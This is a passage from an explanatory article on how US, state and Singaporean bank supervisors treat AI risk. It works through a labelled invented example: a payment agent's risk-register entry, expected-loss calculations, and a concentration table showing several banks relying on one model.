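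| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance, human checks, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit |

Examiners should assess AI under existing risk categories rather than as a separate one. If a language model misreads a borrower's income, the loss is a credit loss. If an agent pays the wrong company, the loss is operational. If a chatbot gives one ethnic group worse terms, the bank has a compliance problem. Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of AI risk the board will accept).

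A bank can still rank its uses of AI by risk, and the framework includes illustrative tiers for this. The OCC suggests basing the rank on the possible consequences, how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April guidance would exclude that agent from model risk management both because it is an agent and because it follows fixed rules.

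Morrison Foerster's more detailed list of factors includes whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do and what else depends on it. The list also includes explainability, so technical complexity still matters to some extent.

### Two entries in a risk register

This illustration of the OCC's example uses an invented bank, invented figures and an invented two-tier scale. The bank's payment agent reads invoices that business customers upload, matches them with the customers' orders and starts the payments. A separate assistant, which uses a much stronger model, drafts internal memos.

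| | Payment agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay customers' invoices that match an order | Draft internal memos for staff to edit |
| Not permitted | Pay a new payee without approval, or raise its own limits | Send anything, or open customers' records |
| Failure modes | Wrong amount or payee, payment of a false invoice, changed behaviour after an update | Invented facts, confidential details in a memo for the wrong colleague |
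| Risk category | Operational, with sanctions checks under compliance | Operational, with privacy under compliance |
| Tier | High | Low |
| Controls | A person approves payments above $10,000 or to a new payee; automatic payments stop at $600,000 a day | An employee edits each memo before using it |
| Evidence | A silent trial on 5,000 invoices, approval logs, a quarterly test of the off switch | A sample of 100 memos a quarter, a list of what the assistant can open |
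| Owner | Head of business payments | Head of the department that uses it |
| Residual risk | About $67,000 a year on average, and up to $600,000 in one day | About $5,000 a year in staff time |

The stronger model has the lower tier because its mistakes reach only an employee, whereas the agent can send money before anyone reviews the payment. If the bank let the assistant email its drafts to customers, it would have to reclassify the assistant, even though the model would be the same.

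The agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and gets 0.2% of payments wrong. It automatically pays 45,000 of the invoices, which are small payments to familiar payees and average $2,000. The other 5,000 average $20,000 and go to a person, who catches eight of every ten mistakes. The bank recovers three-quarters of the money paid by mistake and loses the rest.

Automatic payments: 45,000 × 0.002 × $2,000 × 0.25 = $45,000 a year

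Approved payments: 5,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 × $20,000 × 0.25 = $10,000 a year

Without the approvals, the second figure would be $50,000, so the approvals save $40,000. If each approval takes six minutes and staff time costs $60 an hour, the approvals cost $30,000. Counting only the savings from mistakes, the control is only just worth having, but it also makes the agent much less useful to a thief, who would need a person to approve the new account.

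The remaining $12,000 of the $67,000 comes from a rare event. The bank estimates a 2% chance each year that a faulty update or an attacker causes the agent to misdirect a full day's automatic payments and the bank recovers none of the money. The daily limit caps this loss at $600,000, and 2% of that is $12,000. The agent normally pays about $360,000 a day automatically, so the limit leaves room for busy days.

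But a limit on the total won't stop a smaller fault. If the agent began sending one payment in twenty to the wrong familiar payee, it would misdirect about $18,000 a day without approaching the limit. Over 20 working days, that would add up to $360,000. So the bank also needs to check a sample of completed payments every day. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, as it does for this agent.

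If the trial found ten errors in 5,000 invoices, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 0.37%. The expected loss from ordinary mistakes is then between about $26,000 and $101,000, and the owner should record this range along with the $55,000 estimate.

The examiner framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The 5,000 larger payments have a human in the loop. The 45,000 automatic payments come to about 180 a day. If the agent sends them all in two minutes each morning, a supervisor can't realistically intervene. The bank could fix this by holding the payments for an hour before releasing them.

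The $67,000 figure also excludes harm to people outside the bank. About 92 mistakes a year go uncorrected, so customers' suppliers wait for money they are owed, and some small firms may then miss their own payments.

### State, industry and Singaporean versions

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request, and risk tiers. Unlike the April guidance, this material covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). The material probably matters most to smaller banks, since few state banks have close to $30 billion in assets.

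PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) singles out a "deceptively simple question" for banks and other financial companies: where are they using AI? A bank may struggle to answer because suppliers add AI features to software it already owns. If the payment agent had arrived in an update to an accounting package, perhaps nobody would have written a register entry for it, and without one there would be no daily limit. The question therefore tests whether the inventory is complete, and everything else depends on that.

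The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms, developed the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. It adapts NIST's general framework for AI and contains 230 control objectives. How many apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI.

A detailed list of objectives gives auditors criteria for checking a bank, which the OCC's framework lacks. But the number of objectives a bank meets is a poor measure of its risk. A bank could meet 229 of them and miss the one that would keep its agent from paying new accounts. The auditor should therefore start from the register entry and find the objectives relevant to that entry's failure modes.

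Singapore's approach is firmer. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks and insurers, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, to take effect in stages from 2027. In its November 2025 consultation draft, MAS proposed that firms list their uses of AI, including generative AI and agents, and rate each one on its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS may consider it when judging how risky a firm is. By contrast, the US agencies ruled out criticising a bank merely for departing from their April guidance.

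The three ratings in the Singapore draft would separate the two systems less sharply than the OCC's approach. The drafting assistant would score low on impact and reliance but high on complexity. Counting complexity can be justified because staff are less able to predict how a complicated system will fail. But a firm that averaged the three ratings might spend more time on the drafting assistant than on a simple program that moves money.

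### Should AI have its own category?

The best reason to use existing risk categories is that banks already know how to manage them. The head of business payments knows what a wrong payment costs, how often clerks make one and whom to call when it happens. If clerks get 0.3% of invoices wrong and the agent gets 0.2% wrong, the agent is an improvement, but this would be harder to see if the two figures were in different reports. The head of payments also has the budget to pay for controls and the authority to turn the agent off, which a central AI team might lack even if it understood the model better.

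A separate category would also cause arguments about what belongs in it. The bank would have to decide whether a program with fixed rules counts as AI, and it could count a loss like Binance's twice. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

Critics reply that banks have no instructions, because the April guidance excludes generative AI and the November framework is for examiners. A large bank can hire people to work out what examiners want, but a bank with 40 employees can't. In September, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

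Sorting losses into existing categories can also obscure a common cause. Suppose a bank reports any loss above $100,000 to its board. A faulty model update adds $70,000 in bad loans, $60,000 in payment errors and $80,000 in compensation for wrong answers to customers. Three departments record these losses separately, and each is too small to report, so the board isn't told about the update's total cost of $210,000.

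A bank can solve most of this without a new category. It can label every register entry with the model, version and supplier that the system uses, then add up the entries by label as well as by category. The examiner framework allows this. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's inventory may record where a system came from, and its internal reports may cover concentrations, meaning heavy reliance on one source. But the OCC explicitly states that it is not implying a requirement to aggregate AI risk. The April guidance still treats assessing models in aggregate, including their shared data, assumptions and methods, as sound practice. However, that advice applies to the older models and not to generative AI, where a single supplier is more likely to provide the model for many systems.

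Whether examiners will press banks on any of this is also in dispute. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A loss of $67,000 a year is immaterial to a bank with $30 billion in assets, so examiners who look only at the bank's finances may never ask about the customers' suppliers who were paid late.

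### Failures that no single bank can see

Even a perfect risk register covers only one bank. Thirty banks might each have a payment agent with a 1% chance a year of failing for a whole working day. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more agents fail on the same day is less than 1 in 5,000 a year. If all 30 agents use the same model and fail only when it does, the chance that they all fail on the same day is 1 in 100 a year. Each bank's register would list the same 1% chance a year of losing a working day in both cases.

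The banks' backup plans may also fail together. Each bank could reasonably plan to switch to a second supplier, but that supplier may not have the capacity to take on 30 banks in one morning.

A shared model can also cause losses while it is working. Suppose 20 banks use the same model to assess borrowers in one industry, and each lends $500 million. The model doesn't pick up a warning sign, so the banks expect to lose 2% of the money but actually lose 5%. Each bank loses an extra $15 million, which it can probably absorb. But when all 20 discover the mistake and stop lending to that industry, healthy borrowers can't renew their loans and some of them default too, adding to the $300 million in extra losses across the banks.

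To find such dependencies, a supervisor has to combine information from many banks and identify the suppliers behind each bank's contracted vendors. The following example uses four invented banks.

| Bank | Payments started by agents each day | Supplier of the agent | Model inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 million | Supplier 1 | Model X |
| B | $300 million | Supplier 2 | Model X |
| C | $200 million | Supplier 3 | Model X |
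| D | $100 million | Supplier 3 | Model Y |

No supplier handles more than 40% of the payments, but 90% of the payments depend on Model X. Bank C might not know this, because its contract is with Supplier 3.

In a survey of UK financial firms published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers named. These figures are two years old, and the supplier shares count how often firms named a supplier but don't measure how much business would stop without it. In 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

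In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a threat to financial stability. A year later it proposed indicators for tracking that reliance and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it. In 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for firms that adopt AI, and an official from MAS led the work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a July speech, *Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the FSB aimed to finish its report on these practices for the G20 later that year.

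Better practices at individual banks would help, but supervisors can't produce the table above unless every bank reports the same few facts about each important use of AI: the supplier, the underlying model, how much business depends on it and how long a switch would take. A bank that labelled its register entries by model would already have most of these facts. The OCC's examiners can request them from individual banks, and the agencies could collect them from all banks, but the November framework doesn't require any bank to record them.
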